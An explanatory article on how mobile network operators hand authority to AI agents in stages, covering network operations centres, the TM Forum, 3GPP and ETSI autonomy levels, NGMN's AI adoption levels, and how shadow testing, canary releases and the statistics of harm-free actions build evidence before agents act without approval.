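# Staged autonomy for AI agents in mobile network operations

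## What would an AI agent take over in a mobile network?

Staged autonomy means giving AI agents authority over a mobile network one step at a time. An AI agent is software, here usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing and calling tools. In a mobile network, these tools read alarms, search old fault records and, where the operator allows it, change the settings of live equipment. Operators tend to start with agents that only recommend actions, and plan to let them act alone on a growing range of tasks. NGMN's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), a report from an alliance of mobile operators, places most operators today at level 2 or 3 on an industry scale of 0 to 5. At those levels, software automates separate tasks and people still approve important decisions.

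### The network and the people who watch it

A mobile network has three main parts. The radio access network (RAN) consists of the base stations and antennas that connect phones to the operator's network. The core checks who a subscriber is, connects calls and data to the outside world, tracks which base station serves each phone and records usage for billing. The transport network sits between the two, and Packt's *A typical 5G network* describes it as the backbone that carries traffic from the radio side to the core and on to the internet. *Chapter 3* of an open textbook on 5G suggests picturing one core for each metropolitan area, with dozens or even hundreds of cell towers attached. Engineers call these three parts "domains", and teams, tools and automation mostly follow the boundaries between them.

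Much of the network's work is keeping a call connected while the phone moves. In a handover, neighbouring base stations compare signal quality, use a direct link to select which of them should serve the phone, and notify the core, which then reroutes the traffic.

A layer of management software sits above the equipment. Engineers use an element management system (EMS) to monitor and configure one vendor's equipment, such as its base stations. Operations support systems (OSS) gather alarms, measurements and fault tickets from the whole network. The people who use these systems work in the network operations centre (NOC), the team and room from which an operator watches its network and handles faults. IBM's customer story *Staying connected* describes a Nordic operator with tens of thousands of base stations and several hundred thousand monitored devices, any of which can raise an alarm.

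Telecom Infra Project's *Network as a Service (NaaS) PlayBook*, a manual for companies whose networks serve other mobile operators, describes how staff on shift handle alarms. Surveillance staff watch the screens continuously, filter out alarms explained by planned work, group related ones, and open a trouble ticket with a priority. Grouping saves a lot of labour. In an example from INOC's *The Anatomy of a Modern NOC Operation*, one cut fibre sets off 50 alerts, which should become a single incident. A tier 1 engineer tries to solve the ticket remotely, and most tickets should end there. Harder ones go to tier 2, where engineers usually specialise in one domain, and then to the equipment vendor. If a part has physically failed, somebody arranges access to the site and a dispatcher sends a technician. The average time from the start of a fault to restored service is the mean time to repair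 (MTTR), a common measure of the whole operation.

Diagnosis takes the most judgement. Engineers form a hypothesis, look for evidence and revise it. *ASTRA* (2026), a paper on software for telecom tickets, lists what they have to read: the ticket, earlier tickets and how colleagues resolved them, system logs, and technical documentation, much of it noisy or repetitive. For optical transport links, *Large language models for optical network O&M* (2026) describes engineers comparing the pattern of alarms with known correlations and with each device's role until, ideally, they can name the faulty fibre span, circuit board or module.

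Troubleshooting of this kind is among the jobs operators most want to hand to agents. NGMN's earlier report, *Cloud-Native Next Chapter* (2026), also covers capacity planning and predictive operations. Capacity planning means forecasting where traffic will outgrow the network and deciding what to add, such as a radio frequency, a site, a faster link or more servers. Predictive operations means acting on a forecast before customers notice a problem, for example by moving traffic away from a cell that is about to fill up. An agent's mistakes would be harder to notice in some of these jobs than in others. A wrong diagnosis tends to show quickly because the fault persists. A poor capacity plan may go unnoticed for months, and after a successful preventive repair, no fault occurs to confirm that the prediction was right.

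### One failing cell, four kinds of software

Suppose a cell beside a motorway starts dropping calls one morning. Nobody knows yet that the cause is a router setting the transport team changed overnight. The link between this base station and its neighbour now loses data, so handovers fail and drivers lose their calls.

A fixed script follows the steps its author wrote. For example, it might restart a cell whenever more than 2 per cent of calls drop for 45 minutes. The restart cuts off every call in progress, and if the fault lies elsewhere, it fixes nothing. The script will still restart the cell the next time the same thing happens.

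Machine-learning analytics would probably catch the problem sooner. A model trained on months of measurements can flag a drop rate that is unusual for a Tuesday morning even when it is far below 2 per cent. It may also show that the dropped calls cluster in handovers to one neighbouring cell. The model outputs a warning or a score, and a person or another program has to decide what to do.

A copilot is a language-model assistant that works at an engineer's request. It can summarize the ticket, find similar cases from the past year, retrieve the vendor's handover checklist and draft the change request. The engineer still decides what to ask next, so if she does not think to ask about the transport network, the router may go unexamined for a while.

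An agent starts with the goal of bringing the drop rate back to normal. It calls a tool that reads the handover counters and finds that most failures involve one neighbour. It checks that neighbour for alarms and finds none. It then queries the transport management system, finds data loss since shortly after two in the morning, searches the log of recent changes and traces the problem to the router. Nobody wrote that sequence down in advance, and the agent would have taken different steps if the neighbour had shown a hardware alarm. At the end it can propose restoring the old setting, or restore it and read the counters again to check whether calls are still dropping.

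That describes an agent performing well, but *CTBench* (2026), a benchmark built on realistic telecom faults, found current agents to be "far from reliable telecom troubleshooting operators".

The four differ in who or what sets the steps. NGMN's March report makes much the same distinction. In the simplest automation, people define both the actions and their order. In the next kind, a language model may choose the order, while agents plan the sequence and adapt it as they go. The terms are not used consistently, though. *Agentic AI for Mobile Network RAN Management and Optimization* (Pellejero, Hernández Gómez and colleagues, 2025) uses "AI agent" for narrower software that picks from ready-made workflows, and "agentic AI" for systems that build their own. NGMN defines agentic AI as any system of one or more agents that pursue operational objectives within limits set by the operator.

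An agent that finds the cause of a problem may or may not be allowed to act on it. In a closed loop, a system observes, decides, acts and checks the result without waiting for a person. An open loop stops at a recommendation, which a person carries out or approves. A closed loop need not contain any AI. The restart script counts as one if it rereads the drop rate afterwards, though it is a fairly poor one. With a human *in* the loop, an engineer must approve the router change before it happens. With a human *on* the loop, the agent makes the change itself while the engineer watches and can intervene. In either case, the agent might first test the change on a digital twin, a software model of the network, though the test's reliability depends on how closely the model matches the real network.

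Operators would also like to give instructions as intents, which state the result wanted but not the steps to reach it. NGMN's example is to maintain a latency (the delay before data arrives) of 15 milliseconds. An intent may remain in force for months. The agent turns it into short-lived goals of its own, which change with the state of the network.

### Why operators want agents

The motorway fault began in one domain and caused symptoms in another, and faults like that are a large part of the case for agents. According to NGMN's August report, operators have built most of their automation domain by domain, with little coordination between the loops. Individual steps may run automatically, but the process as a whole still waits for manual analysis and for teams to talk to each other. Telecom Infra Project notes that when NOCs split tier 1 by domain, the teams have to stay in constant contact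 to match alarms to incidents. A repair in one domain can also cause problems in another, and every domain can meet its own targets while the customer's service falls short.

Predefined rules work well for repetitive tasks with clear boundaries, but when a fault falls outside them, staff must reassess the situation, change the workflow or write another script. *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI*, published by NVIDIA, which sells hardware and software for this purpose, separates familiar faults from new ones. When both the problem and its solution are familiar, an agent only has to find the matching script or runbook (a written procedure) and run it. A new problem requires investigation across logs, measurements and simulations, and NVIDIA sees a use for agents that plan their own research in these cases. Once they find an answer, the operator can turn it into a routine,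 so the share of faults that need this kind of investigation should shrink over time.

Expertise is also scarce. NGMN's reasons for bringing AI into operations include the skills gap, the time it takes to restore service, and networks that mix software from several vendors and produce more data than people can read. These are good reasons for wanting help, but weaker ones for wanting an agent that acts, since a copilot also lets an expert do more in the same time, and copilots are the remedy NGMN names there.

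According to RCR Wireless' *Five insights from GSMA Intelligence's new report on AI-era assurance* (2026), roughly 65 per cent of operators regard agentic AI as transformational or high-value. Automated complaint handling was a priority for 57 per cent and autonomous fault resolution for 54 per cent, while 48 per cent thought agents would be valuable for predicting network health. More than 70 per cent of those planning a deployment were aiming for 2026. These figures do not measure how well agents perform these tasks.

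NGMN expects agents to complement the automation that operators already have and to call it as a tool. In the motorway case, the agent needs no new way of reading counters or configuring routers, because existing systems do both. Some radio adjustments have to happen in near real time, within 10 milliseconds to a second, and need stable, predictable timing. NGMN expects specialised software to keep handling these while agents reason about slower and more complicated decisions. *Networks that reason and act*, a white paper from the large equipment vendor Ericsson, also leaves functions with strict real-time requirements to dedicated systems.

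Safety is another argument for this arrangement. Existing tools have a limited scope and a track record, so an agent that can reach the network only through them is limited in what it can do. It can still combine them badly. Restarting one cell is routine, but restarting it together with all its neighbours leaves a gap in coverage, even though each restart would look harmless on its own.

### The price of choosing one's own steps

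An engineer can read a script line by line and work out what it will do in a given situation. This is much harder with an agent, because a language model composes the steps afresh each time and may handle the same fault differently. Pellejero and colleagues describe an agent that plans its own response to a coverage problem by identifying the affected cells, analysing interference, retrieving past measurements and suggesting new settings. They concede that this freedom brings "some unpredictability in behavior and outcomes". Ericsson says more bluntly that networks need consistency and correctness, while generative AI is non-deterministic and prone to hallucination (producing plausible falsehoods). One successful test is therefore weaker evidence of how an agent will behave in future than it would be for a script.

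For this reason, Pellejero and colleagues advise operators to start with plain workflows, add narrow agents where a task needs more adaptability, and build fully agentic systems only where they need that flexibility on a large scale. Many network tasks may never need a fully agentic system.

How much unpredictability an operator can accept depends on what the agent can change. A needless restart of the motorway cell interrupts calls on one stretch of road for a few minutes, while a wrong change in the core could cut off service across a city. Emergency calls use the same base stations, links and core as all other calls, so a bad change can cut them off too, as past network outages have. Operators therefore widen an agent's authority in stages, and before each stage they set a gate, a condition that must be met before the agent moves on. NGMN suggests running even highly capable systems under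 human supervision at first and relaxing it as trust grows. Operators are under pressure to relax it because drivers on the motorway keep losing their calls while an engineer reads the agent's proposal.

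## What do the autonomy levels measure, and what does each leave to people?

Operators that relax supervision in stages usually describe their progress on a scale from TM Forum, an association of telecom operators and their suppliers. *Autonomous Networks* (Boasman-Patel, Sun and colleagues, 2019) defined its six levels, from L0 for manual operation to L5 for full autonomy. The paper's contributors came from four operators, the equipment makers Huawei and Ericsson, and TM Forum. By August 2026, according to Telecoms Tech News (2026), 95 operators and technology companies had signed a manifesto committing them to this framework.

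3GPP, which writes the technical specifications for mobile networks, has its own version of the levels in TS 28.100. ETSI's *Levels of autonomous network* (2024), the European edition of that text, describes who does which task in more detail than the 2019 paper.

### Who does what at each level

Both versions break a job into five groups of tasks. Awareness means collecting data from the network and cleaning it up. Analysis means finding out what is wrong, or what is about to go wrong, and recommending remedies. Somebody or something then has to choose a remedy (decision) and apply it (execution). Intent handling sits above these four. It turns the result the operator wants into rules for the other tasks, and later checks whether the network delivered it. The 3GPP version divides the work like this:

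| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Human | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| L1, assisted | Human and system | Human and system | Human | Human | Human |
| L2, preliminary | System | Human and system | Human and system | Human | Human |
| L3, intermediate | System | System | Human and system | Human and system | Human |
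| L4, advanced | System | System | System | System | Human and system |
| L5, full | System | System | System | System | System |

The system takes over execution first and intent handling last. At L2, it carries out every action, but people decide which actions to take. The system starts to share those decisions at L3 and takes them over at L4, where people keep only part of the intent handling.

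The 2019 table differs from 3GPP's in two places, each time involving the system one level later. Boasman-Patel and colleagues left all the awareness work at L1 and all the analysis at L2 to people, whereas 3GPP gives the system a share of both. If an operator reports "L2" without naming the version, readers can't tell whether its software does any analysis.

"Human and system" is the vaguest entry in the table. ETSI notes that the form of the collaboration depends on the scenario and that the framework does not address it. L3 could mean that an engineer approves every action, which is a human in the loop, or that the system handles some faults alone and passes the rest to an engineer, which is close to a closed loop with a person on call. The difference matters a great deal to anyone worried about a wrong action.

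"Human" also includes people who use tools, so an engineer who picks a remedy with a copilot's help could still count as a human making the decision.

A level also doesn't show how much AI an operator uses. ETSI counts both rule-based control and machine learning as ways to make a network autonomous. Up to L3, the system does much of its work under rules or policies that people have written, which the specification calls control information. A good enough set of scripts could bring a simple task to a fairly high level without any AI agent.

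### What passes to the system when something breaks

For fault management, ETSI splits the five groups into eleven tasks. Most of the change happens between L2 and L4. In the table below, "by rules" means that people specify the rules the system follows.

| Fault-management task | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect fault data | System, by rules | System | System |
| Filter out redundant alarms | System, by rules | System | System |
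| Recognise a fault | System, by rules | System | System |
| Identify its type and the equipment affected | System, by rules | System | System |
| Find the root cause | Human | System, by rules | System |
| Predict faults | Human | System for certain faults, by rules | System |
| Work out possible recovery actions | Human | System for certain faults, by rules | System |
| Choose the recovery action | Human | System for certain faults, by rules | System |
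| Carry it out | System | System | System |
| Turn the intent into rules | Human | Human | System in certain scenarios, by rules |
| Check whether the network met the intent | Human | Human | System in certain scenarios, by rules |

If a changed router setting made the motorway cell drop calls, an L2 system would recognise the fault and narrow it down to the handovers with one neighbouring cell. An engineer would have to find out why those handovers fail and choose a fix, which the system would then apply. An L3 system might follow rules written by engineers to trace the failed handovers to the data loss and then to the router. It could also choose to restore the old setting, if this kind of fault were on the list of those it may handle. An L4 system would do all of this without needing a person at any step.

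At L4, people still have to ask for a result, for example that the network recover from radio faults within 30 minutes. The system can turn that request into thresholds and recovery rules, using translation rules that people specified beforehand. At L5, the system generates the translation rules as well. The aim can still come from people at L5, because ETSI defines intent handling as translating an intent that comes from an operator or a customer. Telecoms Tech News goes further than the specification when it describes L5 as the level at which a system sets its own intents.

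The specification also gives human-reviewed decisions priority over conflicting system-generated ones at every level, including L5. This protects the network only if somebody has reviewed the decision, and L4 doesn't require anyone to. For L5, ETSI says only that people can choose to supervise the system's actions.

Physical repair does not count towards the autonomy level. ETSI does not expect the system to replace a burnt-out circuit board, even when there is no backup and remote remedies have failed. An operator could therefore reach L5 in fault management and still send technicians to sites at night.

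Exceptions are harder to place in the levels. Telecoms Tech News cites the research firm TeckNexus, which follows 50 operators and found none that had removed the human reviewer from exception handling. The article treats this as what L4 requires. But the 3GPP table has no column for exceptions, and at L4 it assigns the whole decision to the system. An operator can reconcile human review of exceptions with the table by claiming L4 only for the standard flow of work. The scope of that claim then depends largely on how many faults the operator calls non-standard.

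The same level can also mean different things in different jobs. ETSI lets the system analyse root causes under rules set by people at L2 in network optimization, which covers work such as improving weak coverage, but not until L3 in fault management.

### One job in one part of the network

The 2019 table also has an "applicability" row, where the entry is "select scenarios" for L1 to L4 and "all scenarios" for L5. In TM Forum's usage, a scenario combines an operation flow with a network domain, such as fault management in the RAN. A level below L5 therefore applies to one such combination rather than to the operator as a whole.

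The combination can be narrow. In June 2026, Ericsson and NBN Co, which runs Australia's national broadband network, received a validated L4 for assuring a single service in the fixed wireless domain. According to Telecoms Tech News, the job was to manage atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades the service. Ericsson says the system predicts the degradation, isolates its cause and applies a fix without human intervention "in the standard operational flow". The rating does not measure how NBN Co handles a failed router or plans a new site.

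The domain matters as much as the job. ETSI distinguishes autonomy inside one piece of equipment, across one domain and across several domains, and considers the last harder because the domains have to coordinate. In the case of the motorway fault, an operator with L4 for fault management in the RAN might still need an engineer, because the faulty setting belongs to the transport network. A high level in a single domain is therefore weak evidence that an operator has dealt with faults that cross domains, which were a large part of the argument for agents.

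Counts of levels look contradictory for the same reason. An operator may have two highly automated scenarios and run everything else by hand. Telecoms Tech News reports that TM Forum had awarded 40 validations to 17 operators by June 2026, and treats these as scenarios that have reached L4. In a TM Forum survey, though, only 21 per cent of respondents rated themselves at L3 or above overall, up from 19 per cent a year earlier.

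There is no agreed formula for combining the levels of individual scenarios into one level for a whole company. ETSI calls the overall level "a comprehensive reflection" of the separate ones but doesn't say how to calculate it. TM Forum and NGMN both place most operators between L2 and L3. In *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks*, Bain, which works with TM Forum on these assessments, puts most of them at L1 to L2 across all domains and applications. Both estimates could be honest assessments of the same networks.

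Bain's averages by type of job are more useful. Operators rated their own work an average of 3.9 for both energy efficiency and service assurance, 2.7 for fault management and only 1.9 for change management, which covers adjustments to equipment and settings, from setting up a service to upgrading the network. Bain adds that the leading operators have started with the easier cases, so these averages probably overstate the industry's progress. The low score for change management is a reason for caution about letting agents act. An operator's software may clear familiar faults by itself while people still make most planned changes by hand, and an agent with permission to reconfigure the network would be working where the tools are least mature.

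Capacity planning fits the scale less well. TS 28.100 does not cover network planning, although TM Forum has since added it to the scenarios operators can assess.

### How a network gets a score of 3.2

ETSI's *Study on evaluation of autonomous network levels* (2025) describes assessment in three steps. The assessor picks what to evaluate, such as coverage optimization in the RAN, matches the operator's workflow to the standard list of tasks, and then compares who does each task with the definitions of the levels. The result is a whole-number level. In ETSI's example, a system rated L2 collects coverage data and finds the cause of weak spots using rules people set, then carries out the remedy they chose.

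Two systems at L3 can differ a lot, so assessors also calculate a finer score than the whole-number level. 3GPP chose not to standardize this calculation because it depends on what the evaluator wants to know, but TM Forum published a method. Its *Autonomous Network Levels Evaluation Methodology* (IG1252, 2023) divides an operator's processes into sub-processes and then single tasks, and sets criteria for judging each task. Assessors do this offline, for all or part of a network.

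Few operators had the tools to apply such a method. TM Forum's *Autonomous Network Level Evaluation Tool (ANLET)* (2024) was meant to help by turning the level standards into questionnaires. According to TM Forum's *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment*, the questionnaires cover tasks in all five groups and add weights and detailed scoring criteria to the 3GPP and ETSI grades.

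A score of 3.2 thus places a scenario slightly above L3 overall, with some tasks above that point and others perhaps below it. A simplified sum shows the problem. Suppose an assessor grades only five fault-management tasks and weights them equally. This is an illustration and not TM Forum's actual formula:

| Task | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Collect fault data | 4 | 3 |
| Filter alarms | 4 | 3 |
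| Find the root cause | 3 | 3 |
| Work out possible recovery actions | 3 | 3 |
| Choose the recovery action | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 3.2 | 3.2 |

An engineer chooses every recovery action in network A, because a grade of 2 leaves that task to people, while the software chooses them all in network B. The two networks have the same score, but an operator would want very different safeguards for each. Doubling the weight of the last task changes the scores to 3.0 for A and 3.3 for B, but a reader still could not tell from those numbers alone who makes the decision. 3GPP's whole-number comparison would probably rate network A at L2, since the system has no part in choosing the recovery action.

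Real scores have the same weakness. Bain reports that the Thai operator AIS had a validated score of 3.2 for fault management in the RAN in October 2024 and 3.8 by November 2025. Readers can't tell from these two figures which tasks moved from people to software. NBN Co's 4.0 is easier to interpret because it came from the highest available answer in all eight capability areas, so the average includes no weaker area. For any lower score, the grade for each task is more useful than the overall figure, and the grade for decisions is the first one to ask for.

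### NGMN's different ladder

In its March 2026 report, NGMN introduced another set of levels, numbered 1 to 5, that describe how ready an operator is to use AI in running its network. NGMN ties each level to a grade in the Cloud-Native Maturity Model from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an industry body for cloud software. Cloud-native software consists of small components that a platform can start, move, update and replace automatically.

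The maturity model runs from 0, for an operator that has adopted none of the practices, to 5, for one that improves continuously. In between, practices are ad hoc (1), basic but inconsistent (2), standardized (3) or actively measured (4). An assessor looks at people, processes and technology, and at business outcomes such as cost and service quality. NGMN requires an operator to meet the grade in people, processes and technology, so new software alone will not lift an operator whose staff and procedures lag behind. This is sensible, because an operator that cannot yet reliably reverse its own software updates is in a poor position to let an agent make changes.

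NGMN describes its levels twice in the same report, once in brief and once in detail, and the two descriptions do not always match:

| NGMN level | Cloud-native grade required | Brief description | Detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or above | Automation with predefined rules and steps | Safe pilots, such as summarizing tickets |
| 2 | 3 or above | Defined actions in an order that software may vary | Early live use, such as a copilot for the NOC |
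| 3 | 3 to 4 | Agents plan and adapt with minimal human oversight | Assistants, and closed-loop suggestions with a human in the loop |
| 4 | 4 or above | Systems act independently across domains and set goals | Automatic repair of low-risk incidents, within bounded loops |
| 5 | 5 | Governed autonomy across the whole company | Autonomous operations with human oversight |

The two versions differ greatly at level 3. The brief version's example is resolving tickets autonomously across several systems. The detailed version's examples are an assistant for network planners, risk assessments of changes that a person approves, and suggestions from a closed loop with a human in it. Under the detailed version, an operator could claim level 3 without letting an agent change anything.

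NGMN calls level 4 "Fully Autonomous" in its brief version and "Closed-Loop" in its detailed one. The detailed version describes "safety-gated automation" and limits automatic repair to low-risk incidents. For some radio policies, a language model still only makes recommendations to a person. The detailed version also includes the requirements for staff, processes and technology, and the conditions an operator must meet before moving on, so it looks like the better guide to what NGMN intends, though the names in the brief version will probably be used more widely.

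NGMN's descriptions of level 4 also conflict with TM Forum's levels. TM Forum calls L5 "full" and still has people share in handling the intent at L4. NGMN calls its level 4 "full", and in the brief version systems set goals at that level. These may be only the short-lived goals that an agent derives from an operator's intent, in which case the difference is smaller than it seems. In the detailed version, systems automatically repair only low-risk incidents, which resembles TM Forum's L3, where the system chooses the remedy for certain faults.

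The two scales grade different things, so a conversion table would not help. TM Forum's levels apply to a job in a domain and can be reached with plain rules, while NGMN's apply to an organisation and its use of AI. An operator whose scripts switch off idle radio equipment at night could score close to TM Forum's level 4 for energy efficiency but be at NGMN's level 1 because it uses language models only to summarise meetings. Another could be at NGMN's level 2, with copilots throughout its NOC, and still leave every decision to engineers. The requirement for cloud-native software also makes an operator's progress depend partly on its suppliers, and NGMN concedes that many of them still price their products as closed, vertically integrated packages.

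TM Forum also has a company-wide scale. Its *Autonomous Operations Maturity Model Scoring Methodology* covers six dimensions, including strategy, culture and data, and its *Comparing AOMM and Autonomous Network Levels Evaluations* presents the scale as a complement to the scores for single scenarios. NGMN's levels are probably closer to this scale than to the single-scenario scores, even though they share the label "L4" with those scores.

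### How much the system does, and how well

The main objection to the levels is that they grade how much of the work the system does, not how well it does it. Software that always picked the wrong remedy would still satisfy the L4 entry for decisions in the 3GPP table, as long as it picked without human input.

Boasman-Patel and colleagues seem to have assumed that performance would improve with autonomy. In 2019 they expected services to take weeks to fix at L0, hours at L2, minutes at L3 and seconds at L4, and to "never fail" at L5. The 3GPP framework that assigns tasks to levels includes no repair times. Measurements are needed to show whether networks at higher levels recover faster.

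Some of the criticism comes from inside the industry. Qian Bing, a research and development director at China Telecom, told a TM Forum class that assessments should also cover whether customers' experience has improved and how many people use a feature. He questioned the point of reaching L4 or L5 with a capability that costs too much or that nobody wants.

TM Forum uses effectiveness indicators to measure what an operator gains from autonomy in growth, customer experience and efficiency. They include the mean time to repair and the share of faults that staff or software handle on time. ETSI's 2025 study illustrates them with invented figures. Cutting the mean time to recover from radio faults from 3 hours to 30 minutes is a reduction of 83.3 per cent, and raising the share of faults handled on time from 70 to 90 per cent is a gain of 20 percentage points. 3GPP saw no need to standardize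 indicators for faults or radio optimization, so operators can choose which of them to report.

The indicators partly address the objection, because they would show if an operator had reached a high level without improving its repair time. They are less useful for judging whether the software is right. One of ETSI's indicators for radio optimization is the share of problem cells whose root cause the system analyses automatically. In the example, this share rises from 10 to 90 per cent, but it includes incorrect analyses too.

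They are even weaker as measures of safety. Suppose an operator has 1,000 faults in a year. Software clears 999 of them in 30 minutes each, and the other is an eight-hour outage across a city, caused by a wrong change the software made. The mean time to repair is then 30.45 minutes, less than half a minute worse than without the outage. The average doesn't reflect how many people each fault affects. To know whether its agents were safe, an operator would have to count their wrong actions separately, along with the customers each one cut off.

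ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has a separate standard for trust. *Trustworthiness Evaluation for IMT-2020 and Beyond with Autonomous Network Functions* (2025) sets out a process and metrics for judging how trustworthy an autonomous 5G or later network is. The standard gives the objection some support, because an operator that wants to measure trust needs something besides the autonomy level.

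The other weakness is that operators mostly grade themselves. Qian expected that, without external review, every operator would have rated itself L4 by 2025. Staff reporting to managers and companies wanting to announce progress both have a reason to round up. Even honest answers were hard to compare at first. In 2024 about two dozen operators tried the questionnaires on fault management in the RAN and the core, and the first results showed that TM Forum needed to refine the questions to make the scores comparable. Most of the participants then repeated the exercise.

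In 2025 TM Forum made a service for outside validation of operators' self-assessments generally available, after six operators had piloted it. TM Forum's *DTW Ignite* (2025) describes the resulting benchmark as "independently audited". Only evaluators who have completed TM Forum's training, including practice with the tool, may submit an assessment for validation. Validation should make it harder to inflate a score, but most self-assessments have not been validated. Bain counts 45 operators that have assessed at least one scenario themselves and 13 with validated results, while TM Forum's June figure for validated operators was 17. Operators also choose which scenarios to submit, and they are unlikely to start with the ones where they perform worst.

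The independence is also limited, because TM Forum's members include both the operators that want the grades and the companies that sell them autonomous-network products. IBM, one of the first members whose staff took the training, advises operators on reaching higher levels. The validated scores may still be accurate, and an outside evaluator with a fixed questionnaire is clearly better than none. But the evaluator confirms only the answers to that questionnaire. A validated 4.0 is decent evidence that software makes the decisions in one scenario, but an operator still needs its own records of wrong diagnoses and reversed changes to know whether software should be making them.

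## What must be shown before an agent is given more authority?

An autonomy level describes who makes the decisions. Before handing an agent the next decision, an operator also needs to know how earlier ones turned out and how much of that evidence is enough. NGMN's March report sets some conditions for leaving each of its AI adoption levels, but they mostly concern the operator's organisation, so the operator still has to build its own case for giving each agent more authority.

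### NGMN's conditions for moving up

| NGMN level | Conditions for leaving it | Outcomes NGMN expects at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approved written policy, model card template, scanning for personal data, review checklist for pilots | Faster access to knowledge, no data leaks |
| 2 | Model registry and signed artefacts, evaluation reports before go-live, service targets for delay and quality, basic monitoring | MTTR down 10–20% on targeted incidents |
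| 3 | Service targets reliably met in two or more services, automatic rollback, drift detection, a working model governance board | Ticket handling time down 20–30% |
| 4 | Documented set of closed loops with a risk taxonomy, no P1 safety incidents over "N quarters", validated pipelines for confidential data, a pilot of cost- and carbon-aware scheduling | MTTR down 30–50%, no critical incidents from automatic repair |

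The conditions for leaving level 1 are mostly paperwork, which is reasonable because the pilots run in a sandbox, away from the live network. The most likely harm at this stage is a leak of customer data. A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails.

To leave level 2, an operator has to know exactly which software it is running. A registry lists the approved model versions, and a digital signature shows whether anyone has altered the files since approval. Without these records, the operator can't count an agent's good results in March as evidence about the agent running in June, because the model may have changed.

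Closed loops begin at level 4, so the conditions for leaving level 3 are the last check before agents act by themselves. The operator must reliably meet its targets in at least two services, but these could be a customer-care assistant and a network-planning assistant, both of which are among NGMN's examples for this level. The operator could then qualify with no record of whether an agent's proposed repairs would have worked.

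Drift detection, another of the level 3 conditions, means watching for gradual changes in the incoming data or the model's answers that make the model less accurate. The term "automatic rollback" is ambiguous. In software deployment it usually means returning to the previous version of a program, which here could be the model. An operator also needs a way to restore router settings before letting an agent change them.

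At level 4, an operator's agents already repair low-risk faults alone. To leave that level after a period of this work, the operator must have documented these repair loops, sorted them by risk and gone "N quarters" without a P1 safety incident. A P1 incident is one of the highest priority, typically a large loss of service. NGMN gives no value for N and doesn't explain what makes a P1 incident a safety incident. An operator that counts only the outages its agents caused will record fewer incidents than one that also counts outages they prolonged.

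The outcomes in the right-hand column are targets, and NGMN gives no supporting data or baseline for them. If repairs take 3 hours on average before any AI is used, and both MTTR targets are measured from there, meeting them would bring the average down to between 2 hours 24 minutes and 2 hours 42 minutes at level 2, and between 1 hour 30 minutes and 2 hours 6 minutes at level 4. The level 2 target also covers only "targeted incidents", which the operator picks. Faster repair isn't a condition for moving up, so an operator whose repair times had not improved could still go on to closed loops.

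### Building a record for one agent

Suppose the operator in the motorway example wants its agent to restore changed router settings without asking. It can start with offline tests, which put no customers at risk. The operator gives the agent the alarms and measurements from several hundred past faults, without the outcomes, and compares its diagnoses with the causes engineers recorded. It can also let the agent try its repairs on a digital twin. TM Forum has a project to provide a shared sandbox where operators, cloud companies and suppliers can test agents together.

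Offline tests can include dangerous faults that an operator would not want to wait for. However, engineers may have recorded the wrong cause of a fault, and the model may have seen similar tickets in training. Hindsight can also distort the results. Outshift, an innovation unit of the equipment maker Cisco, claims to have shown, using agents and a digital twin, that a real outage at the Swiss operator Swisscom was preventable. But this was a single outage that had already happened, and to judge whether the agents would have helped on the day, an operator would also need to know how often they raise false alarms.

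In shadow mode, the agent works on live data, but the operator only records its decisions and compares them with what the engineers did. In an invented example, an agent sees 500 faults and makes the same choice as the engineers in 450. Reviewers go through the other 50 and find that the agent's choice was as good as the engineers' in 20 cases, useless but harmless in 28, and would have cut off customers in 2. Those two harmful choices should decide whether the agent moves to the next stage, even though the agreement rate is 90 per cent. Reviewers should also check a sample of the 450, because the agent and the engineers may have made the same mistake.

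Nobody carries out the agent's choices in shadow mode, so the operator can't observe their effects. If the agent would have restarted the router but the engineer restored the old setting, the operator learns only that the engineer's repair worked. That repair also changes the network, so it's hard to compare the agent with the engineer after their choices diverge.

Open-loop advice fills part of this gap, because engineers carry out the recommendations they accept and can see what happens. These results will overstate the agent's performance, since the engineers have already rejected the worst recommendations. An operator should therefore also count the rejected recommendations and record why they were rejected.

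This is also a good time to check the agent's confidence scores. Cisco's Tom Foottit describes such scores as part of the company's approach in RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network*. If an agent gives 200 recommendations a confidence of 90 per cent, about 180 should be right. If only 140 are, the operator shouldn't use the score to decide which actions can skip approval.

A canary release lets the agent act on a small part of the network first. If it starts with 20 cells that each carry 5,000 calls a day, and 0.5 per cent of calls normally drop, the operator expects about 500 dropped calls a day. A rise to 600 would be noticeable compared with similar cells where the agent isn't active. But if the agent's change breaks only one cell in 1,000, there is a 98 per cent chance that none of the 20 will show the problem. Some changes don't suit a canary release, because a setting in the core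 may affect every customer at once.

After a successful canary release, the operator can let the agent take one class of low-risk action without human approval, such as undoing a router change made in the past 24 hours when the old setting is on file. NGMN lists shadow and canary testing among the standard processes for level 3 but doesn't say how long an operator should run either test.

### How many clean actions are enough?

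Suppose every action has the same chance *p* of doing harm, independently of the others. The chance of *n* harmless actions in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After such a record, we can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of *p* that would produce it less than 5 per cent of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on *p* of roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

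| Clean actions | Highest harm rate still plausible | Time needed at 40 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 2.5 days |
| 600 | 1 in 200 | 15 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 75 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 2 years |

Forty actions a day may be optimistic. By Deutsche Telekom's own count, which Geelen gives in *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*, the operator's RAN Guardian Agent triggered over 100 repair actions autonomously in its first month. Even if 100 actions caused no harm, the true harm rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 100. At 100 actions a month, it would take two and a half years to reach 3,000.

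Requiring a spotless record also rejects good agents. An agent that does harm once in 3,000 actions does so a third as often as a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows, yet it has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 3,000 actions without harm. The operator could instead extend the test to about 4,750 actions and allow one harmful action, which supports the same limit with the same confidence. The same agent would have a 53 per cent chance of passing that test.

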